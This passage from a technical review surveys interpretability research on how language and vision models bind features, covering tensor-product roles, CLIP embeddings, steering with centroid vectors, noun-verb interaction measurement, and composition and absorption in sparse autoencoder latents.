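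Conditional independence fails in the same situation. For a picture of a red house beside a blue bike, "a red house" and "a blue bike" should each get a probability of one half, and "a red bike" should get zero. But red and bike each have a probability of one half, so if they were independent, "a red bike" would get a quarter.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure of how much a model knows about binding. Let F be the list of features present in a scene, O the list of objects present, and Z the activation. Binding information, with the features taken into account, is

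I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example above, both scenes contain the same four features. If the two scenes are equally likely, knowing which objects are present gives one bit of information, and a plain sum of the features contains none of it. This formalises what the first section called separate detectability. In practice, researchers have to estimate both terms with trained probes. A poor object probe makes the binding information look smaller, and a poor feature probe makes it look larger.

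### Copies for each role, and products

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways in which a network could avoid the problem. Their example is a scene with a duck perched on a capybara. One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose the duck is (1,0), the capybara is (0,1), A leaves vectors unchanged, and B rotates them by about 53 degrees. A duck underneath then becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a capybara underneath becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The vector for a duck on a capybara is therefore (0.2, 0.6), and the vector for a capybara on a duck is (0.6, 1.8).

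In two dimensions, these four vectors must overlap. In thousands of dimensions, random matrices would put the copies almost at right angles to the originals, and a probe could read "duck underneath" separately from "duck on top". However, the model would have to keep twice as many vectors apart. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention heads do something similar, since they multiply information by a matrix when they move it between word positions.

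The other main solution is *role-filler binding*. A role is a place in a structure and a filler is whatever occupies it. The model has a vector for each, and combines them with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. Take colours as fillers and shapes as roles, with red = (1,0), blue = (0,1), square = (1,0) and triangle = (1,1). Adding the grids for the two objects gives:

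| Scene | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| red square and blue triangle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| blue square and red triangle | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The scenes now differ, and the colour of the square is easy to recover. The vector (1,−1) gives 1 when multiplied with "square" and 0 with "triangle". Multiplying it with each row of the first scene gives (1,0), which is red, and with each row of the second gives (0,1), which is blue. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two squares of different colours would need a different kind of role, such as position. If a fixed matrix then turns the grid back into an ordinary activation, each role in effect has its own matrix acting on the filler, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's first solution.

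Grids become large quickly. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It gives each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. The text "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" becomes the product of "Denmark" and "krone" plus the product of "Mexico" and "peso". Multiplying this sum by "Denmark" cancels "Denmark" in the first product, since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, and leaves "krone" plus noise.

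The researchers train a network to translate a language model's activations into this code, then query the translation. A successful query doesn't show that the model itself multiplies, because the researchers chose the code. It is also weak evidence that the activations contain the pairing. Most of the pairs are fixed facts, so the translating network could match krone with Denmark from just a list of the words. The main method translates in only one direction, so it can't test whether the model uses the information. A supplementary experiment does steer text with a two-way version.

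### Echo vectors

If a model stores role-specific copies of a concept, the same concept has several vectors. Suppose activations have the form x + Ay, and v is the vector for some concept. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would learn v and Av as separate latents, although they represent the same concept in different roles. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo vectors*.

Wattenberg and Viégas warn that echoes of earlier words could make a good detector a bad steering vector. Suppose a layer adds to each word's activation a copy of the previous word's, transformed by a matrix A. If the vector v represents toxicity, a toxic word leaves v at its own position and Av at the next. A probe trained only on the last, harmless word of each text would learn to detect Av. But if the model's choice of next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av might do little to make its writing less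 toxic. The best steering vector would be some mixture of v and Av, which researchers would have to find by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible possibility, not as something observed in a real network.

### Roles and fillers in language models

Two papers from August 2026 report that language models store sentences in a form close to role-filler binding. In seven language models, McCoy and colleagues approximated the activation at a sentence's full stop with a sum of tensor products multiplied by a fixed matrix. They trained a decoder to write out the sentence from the actual activation, then gave it the approximation instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder still wrote out every one correctly.

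The decoder is a separate network, so this doesn't show that the language model itself uses the structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues edited activations inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b while it did exercises in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. One kind of edit tested binding directly by changing which noun an adjective modified. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then did the exercise as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. Changing only the activation at the edited word worked almost as well for replacing a word but much less well for changing its role. A binding detector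 that uses only one position could therefore miss much of the evidence.

The model seems to combine words and roles by a general rule, which makes the combinations predictable. These results alone don't show this, because they could also arise if the model had a separate, unrelated vector for every word in every role. The evidence comes from the first section's test on held-out pairs, such as "scientist" as subject. If the vectors were unrelated, the best strategy would be to put the other words in place and assign the n held-out words at random, which is right once in n! attempts (one in two for two words, one in six for three). The formula did substantially better than that on the full-stop activations.

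Zhang and McCoy found that, on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 90 per cent of the variation in embedding models and over 60 per cent in language models. Only the subject, verb and object vary in these sentences, so the unexplained variation must come from interactions among the three words or from an imperfect fit. They also built linear probes directly from the fitted formula, without training them as probes, and these largely matched trained ones. The probes for subject and object used the same word vectors, which is further evidence that "chef" as subject and "chef" as object have a common part.

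In both papers, the researchers had to specify the roles in advance. A good fit shows that the formula captures what the model stores, but the model may represent fewer distinctions than the formula does. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's activations end up as if it had computed tensor products.

### Two objects in one embedding

CLIP compresses a whole picture into one vector, which makes binding harder. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studied scenes with two objects that varied in properties such as colour and shape. A sum of one vector per object explained up to 92 per cent of the variation in caption embeddings and up to 84 per cent in picture embeddings. A sum of one vector per property explained up to 84 per cent for captions and 71 per cent for pictures. Most of each embedding is therefore predictable from the properties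 alone, but it also contains some additional information about the objects.

They then subtracted the vectors for the properties and trained new linear probes on the remainder. The new probes identified the properties only around 5 per cent of the time, but they still identified the objects 99 per cent of the time from captions (down from 100) and 85 per cent from pictures (down from 96). This result comes closest in this section to showing that a composed concept is separately detectable, because a detector built from the same property vectors would have almost nothing left to use. But in a picture network with random weights, accuracy on objects also fell only from 71 to 66 per cent, so some of the distinctiveness of coloured shapes in pictures seems to come from non-linear processing itself rather than from learning.

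CLIP's object vectors do not follow a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict the embedding of a scene from a list of its properties, then tested them on scenes made only of unseen combinations. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right properties (over 80 per cent accuracy once training covered more than 30 per cent of the combinations), but for CLIP's picture embeddings they contained the right objects at most 20 per cent of the time. CLIP's vectors for coloured shapes are detectable but largely unpredictable beyond their additive part. This may explain why CLIP often fails to detect that a caption has swapped two colours, because if its picture and text encoders each learned their object vectors case by case, they need not agree on a new combination.

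Models that use a single vector can avoid this failure. When Uselis and colleagues trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, the models learned to recognise unseen combinations almost perfectly. They needed to see about half of the possible objects in training when there were 400, but only about 30 per cent when there were 2,500 or more. An additive rule fitted to these models' embeddings recovered the properties but not the objects. Adding a term that multiplied the property vectors recovered both. Among about 500 models, those that generalised best also fitted the multiplicative rule best.

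Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether current models can match properties to the right objects. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models' accuracy on short statements about one part of a picture with their accuracy on full captions. CLIP lost 2.3 per cent of its accuracy on the full captions. A variant with extra training on near-miss captions lost 3.7 per cent, even though it scored 87 per cent on a standard benchmark, against CLIP's 81. These losses are small, but the test made its wrong captions by inserting a word for something absent from the scene. A model could therefore pass by detecting which properties and objects were present, without matching them to each other.

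### Binding by position

The picture networks that Huang and colleagues tested compute an activation for every patch as well as a summary of the whole picture. The summary held less than half of the binding information, mostly in a form that only a probe that multiplies pairs of numbers in the activation could read. The patch activations together held almost all of it. (This need not contradict the high accuracy of linear probes on CLIP, which came from scenes of two objects and measured correct answers instead of bits.)

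Patches offer a simple solution to the binding problem. If the activation for one patch contains "red" and "square" and the activation for another contains "blue" and "triangle", the features within each patch can be added together without confusion, because their position shows which ones belong together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use position in this way. The models give each object a spatial index that works the same way regardless of what the object is, and binding errors can be traced to failures of this indexing.

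*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines why such errors occur. It compares the similarities between representations of coloured shapes in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, with the patterns expected under Olah's two schemes from the first section. The correlation was 0.93 with the pattern for shared colours and shapes and 0.63 with the pattern for a separate representation of each combination. A model could match the shared pattern well and still have a small component specific to each combination. Because objects shared representations of colour and shape, the model's attention went mainly to other objects that were green or T-shaped when it searched for a green T. Training models to write down the coordinates of the objects one at a time eliminated the binding errors.

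### Steering from one coloured shape to another

The experiment that most directly manipulates vectors for coloured shapes is by Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They combined six colours and six shapes into 36 pairs. For each pair, they averaged activations from pictures that showed only that coloured shape, in 81 different positions, and subtracted the average over all pairs. They call the result a centroid vector. To turn a red square into a blue triangle, they changed the activation h at every patch to

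h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b

where a is the vector for the red square and b the one for the blue triangle, both scaled to length 1. This removes whatever part of h lies along a and adds the same amount along b. The pictures contained many other shapes. Steering counted as a success only if the model then denied seeing a red square, reported a blue triangle, and still reported a third object that should not have changed.

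| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Plain probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probes restricted to ten directions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Probes on the average of all patches | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |

The plain probes detected the right coloured shape with 98 to 99.9 per cent accuracy but did not work for steering. In Qwen, the probes on the average of all patches were less accurate, at 88 per cent, but worked much better as steering vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas warned about this kind of gap between detection and control, though echo vectors may not be the cause here. Savietto and colleagues think the probes learned shortcuts, which are directions that separate the training pictures but that the model does not use in its processing.

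They also infer from the success of the centroids that the model's "internal binding mechanism is additive". The experiment doesn't show this, because each pair had its own centroid, computed from pictures of that pair, and they never steered with the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A model with 36 unrelated vectors, one for each pair, could pass the same test. The inference also doesn't fit the results for InternVL, where centroids did worse than the restricted probes.

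Other results in the study do suggest an additive component. In all three models, pairs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than pairs that shared neither. If the vectors for six colours and six shapes add up perfectly, all 36 pairs fit into ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. Keeping only the ten main directions of the probe vectors raised the success rate in Qwen from 0 to 44 per cent, but those directions came from all 36 pairs, so no combination was held out. The evidence that colour by itself is a reusable part is stronger. Colour centroids from artificial shapes changed the colour that the models reported in real photographs in 85 to 96 per cent of attempts, for instance making Qwen describe a red rose as blue. Shape centroids succeeded in only 1 to 26 per cent.

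The 36-pair test supports the claim that two of the three models have a usable vector for each coloured shape. It provides little evidence about binding, because the red square, the blue triangle and the third object had no colour or shape in common, and because the edit works patch by patch. The edit puts "blue" and "triangle" where "red" and "square" used to be, so their shared position may bind them, however the pair vectors are built. To test additivity, one could compute the vector for a red square as red triangle plus blue square minus blue triangle, without using any pictures of red squares, and steer with that. Researchers commonly add separately derived vectors to steer behavioural traits, but Savietto and colleagues did not try this with coloured shapes.

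## One word used as noun and as verb: measuring what the parts leave unexplained

Many English words can be either a noun or a verb, such as "walk" in "a long walk" and "they walk home". "Walk used as a verb" is a composed concept whose parts are the word and its grammatical class. Houghton and colleagues used such words to measure interaction. They averaged the activations for each word in each class, then used the formula in the first section to split the averages into a word effect, a class effect and an interaction.

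The question comes from a dispute in linguistics. Some linguists think people store only the forms they can't derive from rules, such as "went", and compute the regular ones. Others, who hold the usage-based view, think people also store regular combinations that are frequent. If a language model represented "walk" as a verb by adding its representations of "walk" and "verb", the interaction would be zero.

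### Cancelling the noise

Each average covers only about 15 or 20 sentences, so a measured interaction always contains some noise. Let g be the true interaction and e the sampling error. The squared length of the measured interaction is

|g + e|² = |g|² + 2g·e + |e|²

The middle term averages out over many samples, but |e|² is never negative, so the result is too large on average. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, analyse this bias in brain recordings. The remedy is the split into two halves from the first section, with the dot product of the two estimates in place of the squared length:

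(g + e₁)·(g + e₂) = |g|² + g·e₂ + e₁·g + e₁·e₂

The two errors come from different sentences and are independent, so the last three terms average to zero.

Suppose there is no interaction, and the two halves give the estimates (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.3). Each estimate has a squared length of 0.25, which looks like an effect, but their dot product is −0.12 + 0.12 = 0. The two-half estimate is more variable because it leaves out the products of each half with itself. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that when there is no true effect, it has twice the variance of the biased estimate.

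Houghton and colleagues repeated the split 200 times for each measurement and counted a component as present if the resulting interval excluded zero. They also checked the method on artificial activations in which they had set the size of the interaction. The method correctly measured an interaction of 10 per cent, even when activations varied fifty times as much between contexts as between words and classes.

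### An interaction that nobody planted

Before turning to real models, the researchers trained small networks on artificial languages with 60 words, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Each word appeared 24 times in each class. The researchers controlled how much the word, the class, their interaction and the context each added to the scores of the possible next words. They varied these strengths and the size and type of the network across 37,800 training runs.

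Half the networks were linear, and the others used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In languages with no planted interaction, the widest ReLU networks still had a small one, whose median size was 0.56 per cent of the structure due to words and classes. The method detected an interaction in 45 per cent of the ReLU runs without a planted one, compared with the 5 per cent expected from false alarms. The linear networks can't produce an interaction from additive inputs, because a linear function of a sum is the sum of the function's values for the parts.

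A single unit shows how a ReLU network can do this. Suppose "walk" adds 1 to the unit's input, "run" adds 0, use as a noun adds 0 and use as a verb adds −1. The input is then 1 for "walk" as a noun, 0 for "walk" as a verb, 0 for "run" as a noun and −1 for "run" as a verb. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the unit is active only for "walk" as a noun. The unit only adds two numbers and replaces a negative sum with 0, but anyone who found it might take it for a dedicated detector of that combination.

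Current language models are transformers, which have non-linear units in every layer, so some interaction can be expected even if the model has learned nothing about a particular word in a particular class. The 0.56 per cent from the artificial learners is not a suitable baseline for a transformer, because those learners had one hidden layer and no attention. A better baseline would be a transformer trained on text generated by purely additive rules.

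### Six language models

Houghton and colleagues then measured six transformers with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were BabyLM models, trained on about as much text as a child might encounter, repeated twenty times. The other three were Pythia models, trained on about a hundred times as much text in total. In a collection of English text with grammatical labels, the researchers found 78 words that occurred at least ten times each as noun and as verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times each as subject and as object. They treated "walk" and "walking" as different words, so both uses of each word had the same spelling.

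The table gives the share of each component at the last layer, as a percentage of the structure due to words and classes.

| Contrast and models | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, BabyLM | 81–84 | 5–7 | 10–13 |
| Noun or verb, Pythia | 66–69 | 8–10 | 24–25 |
| Subject or object, BabyLM | 89–90 | 4–5 | 5–7 |
| Subject or object, Pythia | 83–84 | 7–8 | 9 |

These figures exclude variation due to a word's context. Of all the variation between individual occurrences, the word accounts for 19 to 38 per cent, the class for 1 to 3 per cent and the interaction between them for 2 to 8 per cent. The remaining 56 to 72 per cent is specific to the context.

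An additive rule therefore explains 75 to 95 per cent of the structure due to words and classes, but mostly because it includes the word's own effect. It is much worse at predicting how a word's activation changes between its two uses. That change has a part common to all the words, which comes from the class effect, and a part specific to each word, which comes from the interaction. In the largest Pythia model, the noun-verb shares are 8.4 per cent for class and 24.6 per cent for interaction, so the common part is only about a quarter of the squared length of the change. Predicting "walk" as a verb by adding the average change for other words to "walk" as a noun would therefore remove only about a quarter of the squared error. Across the six models, the common part is 25 to 41 per cent for noun and verb, and 37 to 52 per cent for subject and object.

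The interaction grows with depth, from below 1 per cent in the embedding layer, where the model looks up a vector for each word without using the context, to the values in the table by the last layer. This is expected, because only the surrounding words show whether "walk" is a noun or a verb.

The word and class effects are almost at right angles. Less than 1 per cent of the word effect's squared length lies along the class direction, so removing that direction leaves the differences between words nearly intact. The interaction is less separate, with between 7 and 24 per cent of it in the space spanned by the word and class effects, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for random spaces of the same size. Overlap with the class direction means that some words move farther than others from noun to verb, while overlap with the word directions means that changing a word's class also makes it more or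 less similar to other words in the set.

For both contrasts, the interaction's overlap is smaller in the largest model of each family than in the smallest. Houghton and colleagues report that this overlap becomes more pronounced in wider models, but that is true only relative to the overlap expected by chance, which falls as the number of dimensions grows.

### Context and word meaning

Nouns and verbs occur in different contexts, so the interaction could reflect the preceding words rather than the word itself. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts a word's activation from that of the word before it, using only words outside the study. At the last layer, this prediction accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction, and a non-linear map did hardly any better. But attention can also bring in information directly from earlier words, and the previous word's activation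 may not contain all of it. The test therefore makes it unlikely that context explains most of the interaction, but it doesn't measure context's whole contribution.

Word meaning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the interaction. The verb "book" means to reserve something, which doesn't follow from the noun's meaning, so an interaction for "book" would be expected on either view of storage. The usage-based view makes a distinctive prediction only about regular cases, where the verb means what one would expect from the noun. Houghton and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of word in the language models, so part of their interaction could come from words with two unrelated meanings. Comparing the interaction with human ratings of how closely each word's two meanings are related would help test this.

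Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained a probe to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition and applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In all four text models, the probe's score was lower for more frequent phrases and for phrases whose verb made "up" more predictable. They interpret this as a gradual shift towards storing the phrase as a whole. The result fits that account, but the probe measures only how far "up" is from the ordinary preposition. If "up" moved in the same direction in every common phrase, the score would fall even if the model had no representation specific to "pick up".

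The same idea could be applied to nouns and verbs by testing whether the interaction is larger for words that are common as both. This test would need the split into halves. Without it, the noisier averages of rare words would make their interactions look larger, which is the opposite of what the usage-based view predicts.

### What the probe on the remainder can show

Houghton and colleagues tested whether the interaction also appears in single sentences. They removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs across all the words, then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The word effect can't help the probes, because it is the same in both uses. The table gives the average accuracy at the last layer of the largest model in each family.

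| Contrast | BabyLM | Pythia | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Subject or object | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.50–0.52 |

The remainder is therefore strong enough to reveal the class of most individual occurrences. But this doesn't make "walk as a verb" separately detectable in the sense of the first section. That would require cases where both parts are present and the combination is absent, like the yellow bucket beside a red shovel. No such case exists at a single word position, because if the word is "walk" and its class is verb, it is "walk" as a verb. Separate detectors for the word and the class would therefore identify it.

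The probe result also fits two explanations of the interaction. The model might learn a separate component for each combination, or it might have a signal for "verb" whose direction depends on the word in some regular way. For example, the signal might point in one direction for verbs of motion and another for verbs of speech. Removing the average direction would leave these differences in place, and a probe trained on one word at a time would find them.

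The second account is plausible because the direction for a concept often varies with context. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a concept's direction into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to each context, at right angles to the shared part. When the concept was whether a subject is singular or plural, the contexts were simple phrases such as "the grandfather" and longer ones such as "the grandfather that the father visits". The shared part also worked in contexts left out of training. Treating each word as a context would give the same kind of split for nouns and verbs.

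The variation between words can also be systematic. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, their sensory properties or typical situations. Each word's activation moved in its own direction between prompts, and the main direction of variation explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance. Yet the movements of concrete words were more alike than those of abstract ones. The researchers also predicted a held-out word's movement in one model better than chance. They averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved like the held-out word in a second model. This suggests that the movements aren't arbitrary details of one network. But the method requires the held-out word's movement in the second model, so the result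 doesn't show that the movement follows from the word and the prompt.

### A test on held-out words

To tell the two accounts apart, one would have to predict the interaction for words not used to fit the rule. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a related test that neuroscientists use, cross-condition generalisation, which trains a decoder on some experimental conditions and tests it on others. Here the conditions would be words. Houghton and colleagues instead used ordinary cross-validation, testing their probes on new occurrences of the same word.

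Training a probe on half the words and testing it on the other half would be misleading, because the interactions for each class sum to zero over all the words by construction. If the average interaction for one half points in some direction, the average for the other half must point in the opposite direction, and this alone could make the probe score below chance. To avoid this, the class effect would have to be estimated from the training words only.

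One could then fit a rule that predicts a word's interaction from its word effect, apply it to the held-out words, and check whether the predicted direction separates their noun uses from their verb uses. If it did, that would mean the class signal varies by word in a regular way, much like the products of word and position vectors in McCoy and colleagues' formula. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that each combination is learned separately, because the rule might have the wrong form and 78 words are few for fitting a map between activations with up to 2,048 numbers.

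Research on monkeys suggests why a network might benefit from mixing additive structure with interaction. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, recorded neurons while monkeys chose between offers on the left and right. In their mathematical model, a larger additive part makes it easier to apply what was learned about value on one side to the other. A larger interaction makes this harder but reduces the risk of attaching a value to the wrong side. They found both parts in four of the five brain areas studied. If interaction has the same role in language models, a model should confuse who did what more often in sentences where the interaction between nouns and their roles is weak.

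### Do features also encode how they combine?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin 2026, AAAI) proposes more broadly that a network's activations contain two kinds of information, one about which concepts are present and one about how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. On this view, an ordinary sparse autoencoder would capture only the first kind, because it rebuilds each activation as a sum.

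Claflin added two components to a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents, trained on one layer of a model with 3 billion parameters. One is another linear function of the latents. The other uses products of pairs of latents, which are zero unless both latents are active. Training the autoencoder and both components together reduced the reconstruction error by 41 per cent. When substituted for the real activation, the new reconstruction distorted the model's predictions about half as much as the ordinary autoencoder's did.

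These improvements are weak evidence about combination, because they come almost entirely from the linear component. It accounted for about 95 per cent of the correction when Claflin trained the two components one after another. In the jointly trained version, the linear component alone reduced the distortion by 50.9 per cent, and both components together reduced it by 51.9 per cent. A linear function added to a linear decoder only changes the vector assigned to each latent, so it can't represent an interaction. More direct evidence comes from a behavioural test in which changing one added feature had non-additive effects on formal and emotional vocabulary (p = 0.027). Claflin had selected that feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the test sentences, so the result needs replication.

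In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design more widely, on four language models and three kinds of sparse autoencoder. Their decoder adds products of two and three latents to the usual sum. For example, a latent for "star" and one for "coffee" together contribute a vector associated with Starbucks. The strength of these pairwise terms was almost unrelated to how often the two latents occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the decoder wasn't just recording frequent pairs. Individual latents also classified texts better, by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale.

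The reconstruction error, however, stayed about the same. A decoder with products can represent Starbucks as a combination of "star" and "coffee", while an ordinary decoder can use a separate latent for it, and both may fit the activations equally well. The improved classification makes the first representation useful, but it doesn't show that the language model itself computes Starbucks by combining "star" and "coffee".

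Koromilas and colleagues also report that the learned interactions can steer a model towards the combined concept. But each steering vector was the sum of the two latents' vectors, without the product term. To test the interaction, one would have to add the product term's vector to that sum and compare the result with the sum alone.

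## Yellow shovels: what happens to sparse autoencoder features when an adjective is added

A sparse autoencoder can store "Starbucks" as one latent or as a combination of "star" and "coffee", and its training favours the single latent. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is either the number of active latents or the sum of their strengths. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1,0) and "triangle" as (0,1), which puts a red triangle at (1,1). An autoencoder with separate latents for "red" and "triangle" needs both, each at strength 1, so it pays 2 under either version. An autoencoder with a latent for "red triangle" needs only that one. Latents usually have vectors of length 1, so its strength is √2, and it pays 1 or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists this among the reasons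 why autoencoders fail to learn a unique set of basic features.

Combined latents use up space in the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time. A larger one could learn nine, one for each combination, and use one at a time. Combinations soon far outnumber their parts, so combined latents probably appear mainly in large dictionaries and for common combinations.

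### Composed latents in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for this effect in data with known features. Each data point had one of two features from a first set, analogous to colours, and one of two from a second, analogous to shapes. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. When the colour and shape in each data point were equally strong, the autoencoders mostly learned diagonal directions, halfway between a colour and a shape. The autoencoders learned these diagonals even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently.

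Commenters objected that the data favoured the diagonals. In the first dataset, every point lies exactly on a diagonal, and nothing in the activations indicates which axes the researchers intended. Anders agreed that the autoencoder was not really learning composed features from that dataset.

In the second dataset, the penalty is still lower for the diagonals, but only slightly. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reconstruction is perfect, the penalty averages about 0.94 for the four diagonals and 1 for the four original features. In a third dataset, three quarters of the points had only one feature. The original features would then have had the lower penalty (about 0.63 against 0.77), yet the autoencoders still did not find them reliably. The penalty can't explain those failures, but the training procedure may. As one commenter noted, it often missed the best solution even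 in the first dataset.

### Breaking latents into smaller ones

Leask and colleagues looked for composed latents in a real language model, GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder, called a *meta-autoencoder*, on the vectors of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The meta-autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, it broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

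The entries explained 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' vectors. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the entries for one latent, it chose that latent's description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The entries resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar size. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore partly combinations of latents from a smaller one.

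But the smaller latents may themselves be composed, because the meta-autoencoder also has a sparsity constraint. Some also look like associations rather than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

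A "red triangle" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model does more than add "red" to "triangle", because the sparsity penalty can produce such a latent even if the model only adds them. The latent does show that the activations for red triangles share a direction, and that red triangles were frequent enough in the training text for a separate latent to lower the autoencoder's loss. To look for an interaction, one would have to compare the latent's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

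### Feature absorption

The same penalty can also make a general latent unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The specific latent's vector had a component in the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

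Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution by asking it for the word's first letter and setting the "short" latent to zero. This affected the answer much more than removing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first deleted the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector. So the model's activation still contained the first-letter information, but the dictionary had moved it to another latent. They call this *feature absorption*.

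"A is for Absorption" reproduces feature absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's vector became the sum of both features' vectors. Absorption also occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Since a yellow shovel is always a shovel, a latent for yellow shovels could absorb "shovel" in the same way.

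### The union prediction

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests what happens to the latents that "shovel" activates when the phrase becomes "yellow shovel". If active latents stand for the concepts present, a compatible adjective should add latents without removing any, so "yellow shovel" should activate the union of the latents for "yellow" and "shovel".

Suppose "shovel" activates latents 1 to 4 and "yellow" activates 5 and 6. If "yellow shovel" activates 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, it activates four of the six expected latents, for a *recall* of 0.67. Four of the five latents it activates are expected, for a *precision* of 0.8.

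Bolik and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial activations made by adding known feature vectors. With up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. With up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the prediction failed in small dictionaries but held well once the dictionary had about as many entries as there were features, and sometimes with fewer. It also held in large dictionaries when the features were nearly perpendicular vectors taken from a real autoencoder.

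These tests are easier than real text because the features occurred independently, and Chanin and colleagues found no absorption in that case. The scores also don't show that the autoencoders found the true features, because an autoencoder that mixes features in a consistent way can also pass. In the largest test, the features were not very sparse. Each was active a fifth of the time, so a typical training example contained about 1,000 features at once.

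### What an adjective removes

For the main experiment, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences, each from a noun and five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a …", first alone and then with one to five adjectives in front of it. Each time, they recorded which latents were active at the noun and calculated the share of the bare noun's latents that were no longer active. They did this in eight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

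Typically 20 to 60 per cent of the latents disappeared. With one adjective, the loss rose through the layers and levelled off at around 50 per cent in the deeper ones. Going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points, mostly with the second adjective. When the researchers compared each phrase with the one before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

This contradicts the union prediction, but not necessarily additivity. Adding "yellow" also changes the word before the noun from an article to an adjective and moves the noun one position later. If a model represents "noun directly after an article" as a concept, the latent for that concept should disappear when "yellow" is added. This would also help explain why the first adjective matters most, since later ones only put a different adjective before the noun. Bolik and colleagues likewise suggest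 that going from a bare noun to a described one is a larger change than adding further adjectives. A control sentence such as "This is really a shovel" or "This is my shovel" would show how many latents disappear from small wording changes alone.

The loss rate also gives a latent that barely passed its threshold the same weight as the one that best identifies shovels, so losing half the latents doesn't mean losing half of the activation. And the rate covers only half of the prediction, because it doesn't measure whether the latents for "yellow" appear.

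### Where the lost latents went

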